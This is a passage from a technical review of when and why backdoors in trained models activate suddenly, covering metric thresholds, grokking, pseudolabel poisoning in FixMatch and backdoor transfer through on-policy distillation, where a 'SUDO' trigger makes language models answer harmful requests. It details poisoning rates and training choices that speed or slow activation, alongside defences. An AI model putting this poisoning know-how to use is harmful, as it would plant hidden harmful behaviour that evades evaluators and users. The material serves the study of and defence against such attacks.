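Researchers have argued over the same question about language models that seem to acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most such jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right with probability $p^L$. For a hypothetical attacker's sentence of 20 tokens, this gives:

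| Probability per token (%) | Loss per token | Exact match on 20 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 82 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens. In BIG-Bench, a collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the correct choice was the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

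This is relevant to the code summarisers of Wang and colleagues, where the attack succeeded only if the model wrote the attacker's exact sentence. The formula probably exaggerates the effect there, because the tokens of a memorised sentence are not independent. Once a model has written the first few words, the rest are likely to follow, so the attack's success may depend mostly on the start of the sentence.

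Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small models that appeared to have no arithmetic ability scored above chance when tested on more questions. Similarly, a backdoor with a true ASR of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 triggered inputs, but less than a 1% chance of showing none in 1,000. For part of the time that a backdoor appears dormant, it may already be working at a rate too low for the test to detect.

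Some jumps persist under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested three models at checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, so their results cover training time as well as model size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four choices, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the pretraining loss fell to 2.2, then climbed. The probability of the correct choice began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell both before and after that point. Du and colleagues argue that the earlier fall need not mean the models were getting better at the questions.

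Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied variation between seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The same two groups appeared when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer. As models got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result jumped.

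Zhao and colleagues then changed the training data instead of the model's size. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and trained 80 versions of it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The split at 10% was also clear in the loss on the answers. They did not study backdoors, but this split looks much like the *SilentCall* results near the boundary.

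The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For backdoors, a jump that remains under a continuous metric does not prove that the network has learned a new computation. In the two-weight model from earlier, the trigger takes a third as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% of its full effect as it takes to reach 50%. Even a continuous plot would therefore look flat and then turn upwards, although the network uses the same two weights throughout.

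Agreement between metrics is also limited evidence of a change inside the model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), word length, vocabulary and the statistics of correct and incorrect words all changed between about steps 230 and 250, in all five seeds. The paper presents this as evidence that the model reorganised internally. But all of these metrics measure the model's output, so a single threshold in how the model chose that output could have changed them all at once.

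### Triggers that never appeared in training

An experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, is a better candidate for a change in what a model computes. They fine-tuned a language model to answer as different US presidents. The trigger was an eight-digit code in the prompt that looked random but contained the president's number in order of office. They left out all training examples and codes for Barack Obama and Donald Trump, the 44th and 45th presidents. They then tested whether the model would answer as the right president when given a code containing 44 or 45.

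The model generalized to the held-out presidents with some random seeds but not others. In the successful runs, accuracy on those presidents stayed at chance through the first epoch and rose rapidly in the second, with no matching change in the training loss.

A plausible reason is that the model could do well in training without the rule. It could learn separately that codes containing 16 go with Abraham Lincoln and codes containing 32 go with Franklin Roosevelt. To answer correctly for 44, it had to connect the digits with the order of the presidents, which it had learned in pretraining. Memorizing the pairs and learning the rule can fit the training examples equally well, so the loss doesn't have to change when the model moves from one to the other.

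This test is much harder than an ordinary ASR test, which puts a trigger from the training data on new inputs, because here both the trigger and the behaviour were new. The result shows that a backdoor can appear suddenly when a model infers a general rule, but it does not show that a model learns a fixed yellow square or a fixed phrase in this way. Some of the steepness could also come from how accuracy on the held-out presidents is scored, since a slight tendency to sound like Obama may not count as success.

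### Grokking and hidden progress

Betley and colleagues' curves resemble grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns a rule that works on new data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In one run, the network trained on half of all division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the remaining problems improved little until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect.

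In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The trained network treated each number as a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the sum, using waves of only five frequencies.

Knowing the algorithm allowed them to measure its progress before it affected test accuracy. They did this in two ways:

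- Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the parts that use the five frequencies. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those parts are removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorisation.

The run then divided into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | The five frequencies play no part |
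| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised solution |

The new computation thus formed gradually over 8,000 epochs, and accuracy improved suddenly when the old one stopped interfering. This combines the two explanations at the start of this section, since the network did compute its answers differently by the end, but the change was much smoother than the accuracy curve.

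Hidden progress can occur even when a network cannot memorise its training data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities (the products of a few inputs, described earlier), with new random samples at every step. In most of the architectures, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell quickly. No network succeeded unusually early in a million trials, as some would have if training were a random search. Their analysis shows that training gradually strengthened the weights on the relevant inputs throughout, without a visible effect on loss or error.

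Researchers still disagree about what causes grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on their main task without weight decay or another form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues observed it in a million-step run without weight decay.

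Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network gets stuck in a partial solution until the randomness of training moves it out. They showed this in small linear networks. From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state that used only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. The logarithm of the waiting time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Because they chose the stuck state deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often networks get stuck in ordinary training.

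### How well the comparison fits ordinary backdoors

A network under attack can either memorise its poisoned samples or learn the trigger they share, much as the arithmetic networks could either memorise their examples or learn a general solution. More data favours the general solution in both cases. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared.

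The size of this effect differs greatly between the two studies, though. For one task, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of all equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, halving the number of poisoned documents only about doubled the time to onset.

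A fixed trigger is also much simpler to learn than modular addition. It correlates with the attacker's output from the first step, so training can strengthen the model's response to it straight away, without a memorisation phase.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CodeT5+ learned in the opposite order to grokking, first responding to the trigger and only later memorising its five poisoned functions. Regularisation may also have the opposite effect. In the arithmetic networks it helps the general solution replace the memorised one, but in the two-weight model it can stop the response to a rare trigger from developing at all.

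Grokking is a poor match for single-pass pretraining because the model has little chance to memorise a poisoned document through repetition. Barak and colleagues' parity runs, which never deliberately repeat a sample, are a closer match. They make it plausible that a model's response to a trigger grows before it is visible in the outputs, although a parity is far harder to learn than a fixed phrase.

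Attack success may also jump when a model trains on its own pseudolabels, because early successes can create more poisoned data and lead to a tipping point.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

An ASR curve alone can't distinguish a threshold from a new computation. A researcher who knows the trigger could take three further measurements at each checkpoint:

| Measurement | Pattern if the threshold alone causes the jump | Pattern if the computation changes |
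|---|---|---|
| Probability of the attacker's output on triggered inputs | Rises well before the ASR | May stay flat until shortly before the ASR rises |
| Push and margin of each input | The gap between them closes steadily | The push accelerates, or inputs split into two groups |
| Internal response to the trigger | The same features respond throughout, only more strongly | New features appear, or different ones take over |

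The researcher should plot the probability on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on an ordinary plot, but it is a hundredfold increase and closes 4.6 points of the gap in scores. For a longer output, the researcher can feed the model the attacker's text and record the probability of each token. This avoids the exact-match threshold and shows whether the first token is the obstacle.

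If margins and pushes both change steadily, a researcher can also test the threshold explanation by extrapolating them from early checkpoints to predict when the ASR will pass 90%. An onset near the predicted step would support the explanation, and one much earlier would suggest that something else had changed. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures could not predict when the arithmetic networks would generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns more generally that tests of a model's behaviour at intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model.

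To measure the internal response, the researcher can record a hidden layer's output with and without the trigger and take the difference. If that difference is consistent across inputs in the finished model, removing it at each earlier checkpoint would show how much of the ASR already depended on it, much as excluded loss does for the five frequencies. Knowing the trigger makes this easier than decoding an unknown algorithm, but the method works only in hindsight because it requires the finished model.

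The internal change may also be uneven. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analysed how fully trained networks differ with the amount of data, the noise or the network width. Near the transition, some neurons had specialised in the new feature while others ignored it. An average over the layer would hide this, so the researcher should also look at individual neurons. WaNet would be a good attack to examine for a new internal feature, because the network separated its poisoned images late in Liu and colleagues' measurements. This would require an ASR curve from the same run.

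Measuring this transition requires closely spaced checkpoints and several seeds. In one run in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), ASR rose sharply between steps 350 and 400, so checkpoints 100 steps apart could have missed the whole transition from dormant to active. If onset varies from run to run, averaging the ASR curves can make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise.

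## Late activation when a model trains on its own outputs

In ordinary data poisoning, a poisoned sample keeps the same label throughout training. Some training methods have no fixed labels for part of the data and instead train the model on its own outputs, either by treating them as correct or by having another model score them. What the model learns about triggered inputs then depends on how it already responds to them. While a backdoor is weak, few triggered inputs reinforce the attacker's behaviour. As the backdoor gets stronger, more of them do, so it can grow faster.

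The two-weight model from earlier gives an idea of the size of this effect. Take a trigger of amplitude 1 in 10% of the data, and suppose that a triggered sample counts in training only when the model itself has given it the target label. Let that share be a fifth at first and rise with the trigger's effect $v$. The growth equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = 2pm\,(0.2+0.8v)\,v(1-v)$$

Starting from $v = 0.001$, this invented example gives:

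| Triggered samples with the target label | Time to half strength | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All of them throughout | 35τ | 22τ |
| A fifth throughout | 173τ | 110τ |
| A fifth at first, more as the trigger gains effect | 137τ | 42τ |

The feedback shortens the wait by only about a fifth, because the trigger has almost no effect for most of that time. But it shortens the rise from 110τ to 42τ, so the curve stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

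### Pseudolabels in FixMatch

FixMatch is a method for training an image classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It handles each unlabelled image in three steps:

1. Flip or crop the image slightly and let the network classify the result. The most probable class becomes the pseudolabel.
2. Keep the pseudolabel only if the network gives it a probability above 0.95. Otherwise, skip the image for now.
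3. Distort the image heavily and train the network to give the distorted version the same label.

For a batch of unlabelled images $u_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,H\big(y_i^*,\,f(T_s(u_i))\big)$$

where $y_i^*$ is the pseudolabel, $m_i$ is 1 if the network was confident enough and 0 if not, $T_s$ is the heavy distortion and $H$ is the cross-entropy. Unlike the thresholds in the previous section, the 0.95 threshold decides which images the network learns from.

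In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) attacked FixMatch trained on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images. They poisoned 500 unlabelled images, or 1% of the training set, all from the target class. Each poisoned image had a small pattern in all four corners, so that the trigger would survive flipping and cropping. Most of the attacks also applied an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels designed to make a network misclassify the image. The attacker controls only the images, because the network assigns their labels.

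Training ran for 100,000 steps, about a tenth of the usual length. At the listed batch sizes, each step includes four or five poisoned images, and each poisoned image appears about 900 times during the run. Its pseudolabel can be different each time.

The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low for many steps, then rose rapidly and remained high. Connor and Emanuele also tracked the pseudolabels of the poisoned images. With weak and moderate perturbations, the share that the network confidently assigned to the target class grew steadily at first. Then, within a short time, the network assigned nearly all the poisoned images to the target class, including some it had confidently assigned to another class.

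They call this a tipping point and attribute it to perturbed images that are too confusing for the network to classify by their content. Once the network weakly links the trigger to the target class, the trigger is enough to push these images over the 0.95 threshold, and they enter training with the target label. Because their content does little to predict that label, fitting them strengthens the link to the trigger, which brings in more images.

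The curves fit this account but don't prove it. A poisoned image contains the trigger, so any network with a working backdoor will assign it to the target class. The share of poisoned images pseudolabeled as the target class would therefore rise with the ASR even if the new pseudolabels did nothing to speed up learning. A researcher could test this by freezing the pseudolabels of the poisoned images shortly before the jump. If the ASR still rose as steeply, feedback would not be the cause.

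### The comparison with fixed labels

Connor and Emanuele ran the same attack on supervised learning, where every poisoned image had the target class as its fixed label. This is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. The attack success rate rose gradually from early in training and jumped at epochs 40 and 60, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its previous value.

FixMatch used a smooth learning-rate schedule, so a cut of this kind can't explain its sudden rise. Under the paper's settings, the learning rate fell by less than 1% over the whole run. The reported networks also used a running average of the weights, which smooths the curves, so the change in the underlying weights may have been even more abrupt.

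The supervised network, however, had 50,000 labelled images instead of 250, and a different batch size and schedule. The comparison shows that the same poison can take effect gradually under one method and late and steeply under another, but because of these differences it doesn't isolate feedback as the cause.

The strength of the perturbation is more revealing, because it had opposite effects under the two methods. These are averages over five target classes, with the largest permitted change to a pixel given on a scale of 0 to 255:

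| Largest change to a pixel | ASR with FixMatch (%) | ASR with fixed labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7 | 32.9 |
| 8 | 93.6 | 82.6 |
| 32 | Attack fails | Higher than at 8 |

When labels are fixed, a stronger perturbation only makes the network more dependent on the trigger, but in FixMatch it also changes the labels, because they come from the network's own predictions. At a strength of 32, the network confidently assigned most of the poisoned images to many different classes other than the target. The trigger therefore didn't predict any particular label, and using it would not have helped the network fit the labels.

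Weak perturbations had a different problem. Nearly all the images got the target label, but their content was clear enough for the model to learn the label from it instead of from the trigger, much as in the gradient starvation described earlier. At a strength of 1, the attack worked well for several target classes but poorly for airplanes, automobiles and ships, possibly because these have distinctive features that are easy to learn.

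A moderate perturbation combines the advantages of both. Most of the images get the target label and establish a weak backdoor, while the confusing ones strengthen it later. Connor and Emanuele tested this by mixing images perturbed at different strengths, with automobiles as the target class. Replacing 25 of 500 moderately perturbed images with strongly perturbed ones made the attack slightly more effective, but replacing 125 made it fail. When they instead blended target images with images from other classes, a few heavily blended images also helped, and too many also made the attack fail.

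A fifth to a quarter of the poison can therefore determine whether the backdoor appears. We would expect this sensitivity if early labels affect later ones, and it is better evidence for feedback than the shape of the ASR curve.

Attacks that poisoned less than 0.6% of the images (300 images) failed. They may only have needed more training, since a full FixMatch run is about ten times as long as these were.

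### Did the trigger come after the task?

Connor and Emanuele report clean accuracy only at the end of training, when it was about 90%. They don't plot it over the same steps as the ASR, so their experiments show that the backdoor became active late, but not whether clean accuracy had settled well before the ASR jumped or was still rising.

There is some reason to expect the network to learn at least part of the task before the backdoor. The attacker supplies no labels, so the network has to recognise the target class before it can assign the right pseudolabels. The attack in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) relies on this. It puts a faint grid over whole images of the target class and leaves them otherwise unchanged, so that the network will label them correctly by their content and then learn to associate the grid with that class.

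In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with horse as the target class, the pseudolabels of the poisoned images moved to the horse class first, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose after a delay. The pattern was similar for ReMixMatch, a related method that trains on probabilities instead of single labels. The network had little confidence in the horse class at first, and the ASR rose after that confidence did.

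The measure for FixMatch is crude because it averages the class numbers. Horses are class 7, but an equal mix of classes 6 and 8 would have the same average. Even so, the order suggests that correct pseudolabels helped cause the backdoor and were not just a result of it. It also suggests that a late onset does not require a tipping point. The model can label unmodified horse pictures correctly without relying on the trigger, so the delay may simply be the time it needs to learn the horse class and then the grid.

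The attack used 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. The finished FixMatch network had an attack success rate of 88.1%. Its clean accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 91.1% for the network trained without poison, so final clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger gave the network an extra clue to the target class. They don't report clean accuracy during training.

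More poison did not always help. Shejwalkar and colleagues found the attack most reliable with between 0.2% and 0.4% poison. With too little, the model gave nearly all the poisoned images the target label, but there were too few of them to establish the backdoor. With too much, it gave some of them other labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the target. Connor and Emanuele saw no such decline up to 5%, although they needed three times as much poison to start with. The triggers, the amount of labelled data and the length of training all differed, so the best amount for one attack is a poor guide to the best amount for another.

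The form of the model's own labels may also matter. On one target class, Connor and Emanuele's attack had an ASR of 99.6% with FixMatch, which trains on the network's most likely class as a single label, but 59.5% with UDA, a similar method that trains on the network's full probabilities. A single label treats a slight preference for the target class as certainty, which could strengthen the feedback, but one run per method is too little to establish this.

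### On-policy distillation from a backdoored teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student language model trains on its own replies to prompts. A fixed teacher model scores each token of a reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Developers use the method to transfer skills and, more recently, to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, tested what happens when the teacher has a backdoor. Their teachers, versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, refused nearly all harmful requests but answered most of them when the word "SUDO" followed. The students, ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 prompts without the trigger and 10 to 100 with it. No prompt came with a harmful answer to copy, so the students could learn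 the backdoor only from the teacher's scores.

Here ASR is the share of triggered harmful requests that the student answers harmfully, as judged by another model and averaged over five test sets. After eight epochs it was as follows, in per cent:

| Teacher → student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2.4 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| 7B → 7B | 1.4 | 49.7 | 82.7 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
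| 3B → 1.5B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 39.7 | 98.4 |
| 7B → 3B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 52.3 |
| 7B → 1.5B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 83.7 |

Judged at this point, ten triggered prompts (a poisoning rate of 1%) look harmless for every pair. Luo and colleagues then trained four of the pairs for 16 epochs on the same prompts:

| Teacher → student | Triggered prompts | ASR at epoch 8 (%) | Epoch 12 (%) | Epoch 16 (%) |
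|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 10 | 2.4 | 44.7 | About 67 |
| 7B → 7B | 10 | 1.4 | – | 27 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 30 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 80.9 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 50 | 20.1 | 91.3 | 96.1 |
| 7B → 3B | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Near 0 |
| 7B → 3B | 50 | 7.3 | 14.0 | About 87 |

For the 7B student with ten triggered prompts, most of the increase came in the last two epochs, so a 14-epoch run would not have shown it.

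The backdoor's activation did not show in the students' safety on requests without the trigger. Before distillation, the 3B student answered 33% of harmful requests without the trigger. In the run with ten triggered prompts, that share was 1.9% at epoch 4, 2.3% at epoch 8 and 3.1% at epoch 12. Using this safety score and an ASR threshold of 40%, the backdoor lagged by at least four epochs. Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the lag as defined elsewhere in this reference can't be calculated.

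The ASR first fell, from 32.5% before distillation to 2.5% by epoch 4. At the start, "SUDO" had no special meaning for the 3B student, which answered about the same share of requests with the trigger as without it. The student evidently learned from the 1,000 ordinary prompts to refuse harmful requests in general, and only later learned to answer those with the trigger. The safety training may itself have delayed the backdoor, because a student that rarely generates harmful answers gets little feedback on them.

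### Repeating the triggered prompts

With fixed poisoned samples, new samples usually helped the backdoor more than repeated passes over old ones, but the opposite was true for these students. The 3B student reached an ASR of 44.7% after seeing 10 triggered prompts 12 times each, but only 2.2% after seeing 30 prompts four times each, for the same total of 120 encounters. The 1.5B student reached 80.9% with 30 prompts over 16 epochs (480 encounters) and 39.7% with 70 prompts over eight epochs (560 encounters).

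One likely reason is that the student writes a new reply each time, so repeating a prompt produces a different training example. The longer runs also spread the triggered prompts over more training steps, which fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

The runs in which ASR never rose used ten triggered prompts over 16 epochs, for a total of 160 encounters. The 1.5B student with 30 triggered prompts had an ASR of only 18.8% after 360 encounters, and the 3B student with the 7B teacher and 50 prompts had only 14% after 600. If the number of encounters roughly predicts when a backdoor becomes active, the flat runs ended long before that point. Ten prompts were not enough in 16 epochs, but they might be enough with longer training.

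### Why the teacher's preference takes time to reach the student

Luo and colleagues trained the students to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's token probabilities $p$ are from the teacher's probabilities $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Each token counts in proportion to the student's own probability for it. With $r(v) = \log q(v) - \log p(v)$ as the teacher's feedback on token $v$, the push on that token's score is

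$$p(v)\,\big[\,r(v) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average feedback, weighted by $p$. A token that the student considers very unlikely therefore gets almost no push, however much the teacher favours it.

In this invented example, a reply to a triggered request can start only with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I can't help with that". The teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 95%. The last column shows the push from ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed example that starts with "Sure".

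| Student's probability of "Sure" | Push in on-policy distillation | Push from a fixed example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.10 |

Training on a fixed example pushes the student toward the attacker's answer most strongly at the start. In on-policy distillation, the push starts about a hundred times weaker and grows as the student begins to favour that answer. If the scores move in proportion to the push, the answer's probability stays below 1% for 79% of the time it takes to rise from 0.1% to 90%, compared with 13% for the fixed example. Luo and colleagues tested the students by picking the most probable token at each step, so an ASR curve would show none of this early growth.

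In practice, computing the feedback for every token in the vocabulary is expensive. Luo and colleagues mostly used top-k feedback, which covers only the $k$ tokens that the student considers most likely, with $k = 16$. For a selected set $S$, the push on the score of token $u$ is

$$g(u) = \mathbb{1}[u \in S]\,\alpha(u) \;-\; p(u)\sum_{v\in S}\alpha(v)$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the teacher's feedback. The first part exists only for tokens in the set. A token outside it gets only the second part, which comes from the fact that probabilities add up to one. If the set contains mainly refusals that the teacher dislikes, the sum is negative and the other tokens gain, but only in proportion to their present probability. A harmful token may therefore need many such small gains before it enters the set and gets direct feedback.

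Luo and colleagues argue that the slow start is explained by the small number of triggered prompts and this limited overlap between the tokens the student considers and those the teacher favours. As evidence, they had the teacher answer triggered requests, gave the 3B student the same text up to a certain token, and measured how often its most probable next token matched the teacher's. They call this Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. With one token in each set, it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

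With ten triggered prompts, agreement rose gradually over the first eight epochs while the ASR hardly changed. After epoch 8, both rose faster. This suggests the student was moving towards the backdoor before its answers showed it, much like the hidden progress in grokking.

However, this evidence is only correlational. A student that has learned the backdoor will agree with its teacher on triggered requests whatever the reason for the delay. Some of the early increase could also come from the student learning the teacher's general style. In addition, the measurement covers only the most probable token in text written by the teacher, while the explanation concerns the student's 16 most probable tokens in its own text. A direct test would be to add the teacher's most probable tokens to the selected set from the start, which should make the backdoor appear earlier if the explanation is right.

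### Feedback on many tokens or on one

The alternative that needs the least computation is sampled-token feedback, where the teacher scores only the token the student wrote. On average, this gives the same update as feedback on the whole vocabulary, but with more random variation. In the invented example, a student that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1% would write it and get direct feedback on it about once in 1,000 attempts.

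In most settings that Luo and colleagues tried, the backdoor appeared earlier with top-k feedback than with sampled tokens. With ten triggered prompts, the 3B student had an ASR above 40% at epoch 12 for both $k=4$ and $k=16$, compared with 1.9% for sampled tokens. With 50 triggered prompts, the 1.5B student's ASR at epoch 10 was about 85% for $k=4$, 70% for $k=16$ and nearly zero for sampled tokens.

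The overlap account predicts that top-k feedback would be faster than single-token feedback, and that 16 tokens would be faster than four. In the 1.5B run, however, four were faster. This could be chance, or something else about top-k feedback may contribute. Luo and colleagues show that cutting off the sum biases the update toward moving probability out of the selected set. This would raise the probability of tokens outside the set, including the harmful ones, possibly more so when the set is small. They did not test whether this bias affects the onset.

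### Clipping the teacher's feedback

Luo and colleagues also tried to slow the backdoor down. Their Lazy Defense uses sampled-token feedback but limits it to a fixed range:

$$\tilde r = \operatorname{clip}\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y),\,-c,\,c\big)$$

where $y$ is the token the student wrote and $c$ is the limit. The rule is the same for every prompt, so the trainer doesn't need to know the trigger. In the invented example, a limit of 1 would cut the average push to a fifth when the student's probability of "Sure" is 0.1%, but only to about two fifths when it is 10%. At 90%, it would change nothing. Clipping thus slows learning most when the student and the teacher disagree strongly, as they do on triggered requests early in training.

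The table gives the ASR in per cent at two epochs of each run:

| Teacher → student | Triggered prompts | Epochs | Top-k | Sampled token | Lazy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 30 | 8, 12 | 66.1, 73.2 | 35.7, 67.2 | 14.0, 47.7 |
| 3B → 3B | 50 | 8, 12 | 73.7, 67.0 | 58.4, 70.3 | 45.0, 69.5 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 30 | 12, 16 | 18.8, 80.9 | 0.6, 20.5 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 50 | 12, 16 | 91.3, 96.1 | 18.6, 80.4 | 1.0, 20.2 |
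| 7B → 3B | 50 | 12, 14 | 14.0, 66.6 | 7.3, 5.8 | 0.0, 0.3 |
| 7B → 7B | 50 | 7, 8 | 33.7, 82.7 | 5.0, 6.0 | 1.1, 7.2 |

The rate of harmful answers without the trigger stayed below 4% in all these runs. Much of the delay comes from replacing top-k feedback with sampled-token feedback, and clipping usually adds to it. But the delay can disappear. For the 3B student with 50 triggered prompts, the three methods were almost level by epoch 12.

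Luo and colleagues therefore describe the method as delaying the backdoor rather than reliably preventing it. A delay protects a trainer who stops before the backdoor activates, but a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and so can't tell when to stop. The low figures in the last column might also have risen with more training, as the 1.5B student's did between epochs 12 and 16.

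### A backdoor that spread within one epoch

Backdoors can activate early in on-policy distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained students for a single epoch of 150 steps on 9,600 prompts, with feedback on the whole vocabulary. Their triggers were rare words in natural sentences, such as "atlas" in a sentence about an atlas lying open beside some notes. With the trigger in 0.5% of the prompts (48 prompts, each seen once), the ASR for harmful requests was already between 32% and 72%, depending on the models. At 2%, it reached 89% for a student and teacher based on Llama-3.2-3B.

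They followed this last pair through training. Over the 150 steps, the gap between harmful answers with and without the trigger generally widened, and the student's internal response to the trigger moved steadily towards the pattern that marks the backdoor in the teacher. They don't describe a long flat phase like the one Luo and colleagues saw.

The student's starting point may explain part of the difference. In the invented example, a student that starts with a 10% probability of "Sure" needs only about a tenth as long to reach 90% as one that starts at 0.1%. Fu and colleagues' Llama student still answered 16% of harmful requests without the trigger after distillation, compared with less than 5% for Luo and colleagues' 3B students. Harmful answers probably never became as unlikely for the Llama student. This is a guess, because the models, triggers, learning methods and amounts of data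 also differed.

With the same number of steps, Fu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation gave an ASR of 89%, compared with 53–62% for training on fixed replies from the teacher, depending on the method. The simple example suggests the opposite, that fixed examples should teach the backdoor faster, at least when the student starts with a low probability. The difference may arise because the example considers only the first token, while a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no correction once its own reply starts differently.

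Fu and colleagues also tested whether the student has to produce harmful answers before it can learn the backdoor. They deleted every harmful reply the student wrote during training and gave it the teacher's feedback only on the rest. The ASR still rose with the share of triggered prompts, much as it had before. They conclude that the backdoor does not come from the student reinforcing its own harmful replies.

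This rules out one form of self-reinforcement but not the weaker form in the example. Even when the student writes a refusal, feedback on the whole vocabulary raises the student's probability of "Sure", which makes the next update toward "Sure" stronger. The probability can therefore start to grow faster before the student has written any harmful replies. With sampled-token feedback, the filter might have a larger effect, because the student gets direct feedback on a harmful token only if it writes that token.

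Fu and colleagues also tested where the student's backdoor comes from. For each prompt, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the trigger and used that average for both versions of the prompt. This removed the difference made by the trigger but kept the rest of the teacher's feedback. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. Because the researchers changed the feedback themselves, this is stronger evidence about its role than the agreement measured by Luo and colleagues, but it concerns whether the backdoor forms and not when.

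Fu and colleagues turned this result into a defence. A language model replaces rare words in each prompt with synonyms, and the program compares the teacher's predictions for the two versions. If the predictions differ by more than a small threshold, the student learns from those for the rewritten prompt. In the Llama pair, this lowered the ASR from 89% to 15%. Unlike clipping, which targets the speed of learning, this defence targets the source of the backdoor, but it depends on the trigger being a rare word that the language model can replace. They measured the result after 150 steps, so it is unclear whether the remaining signal would produce a stronger backdoor in a longer run.

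## What stopping early or training longer on clean data does to a backdoor

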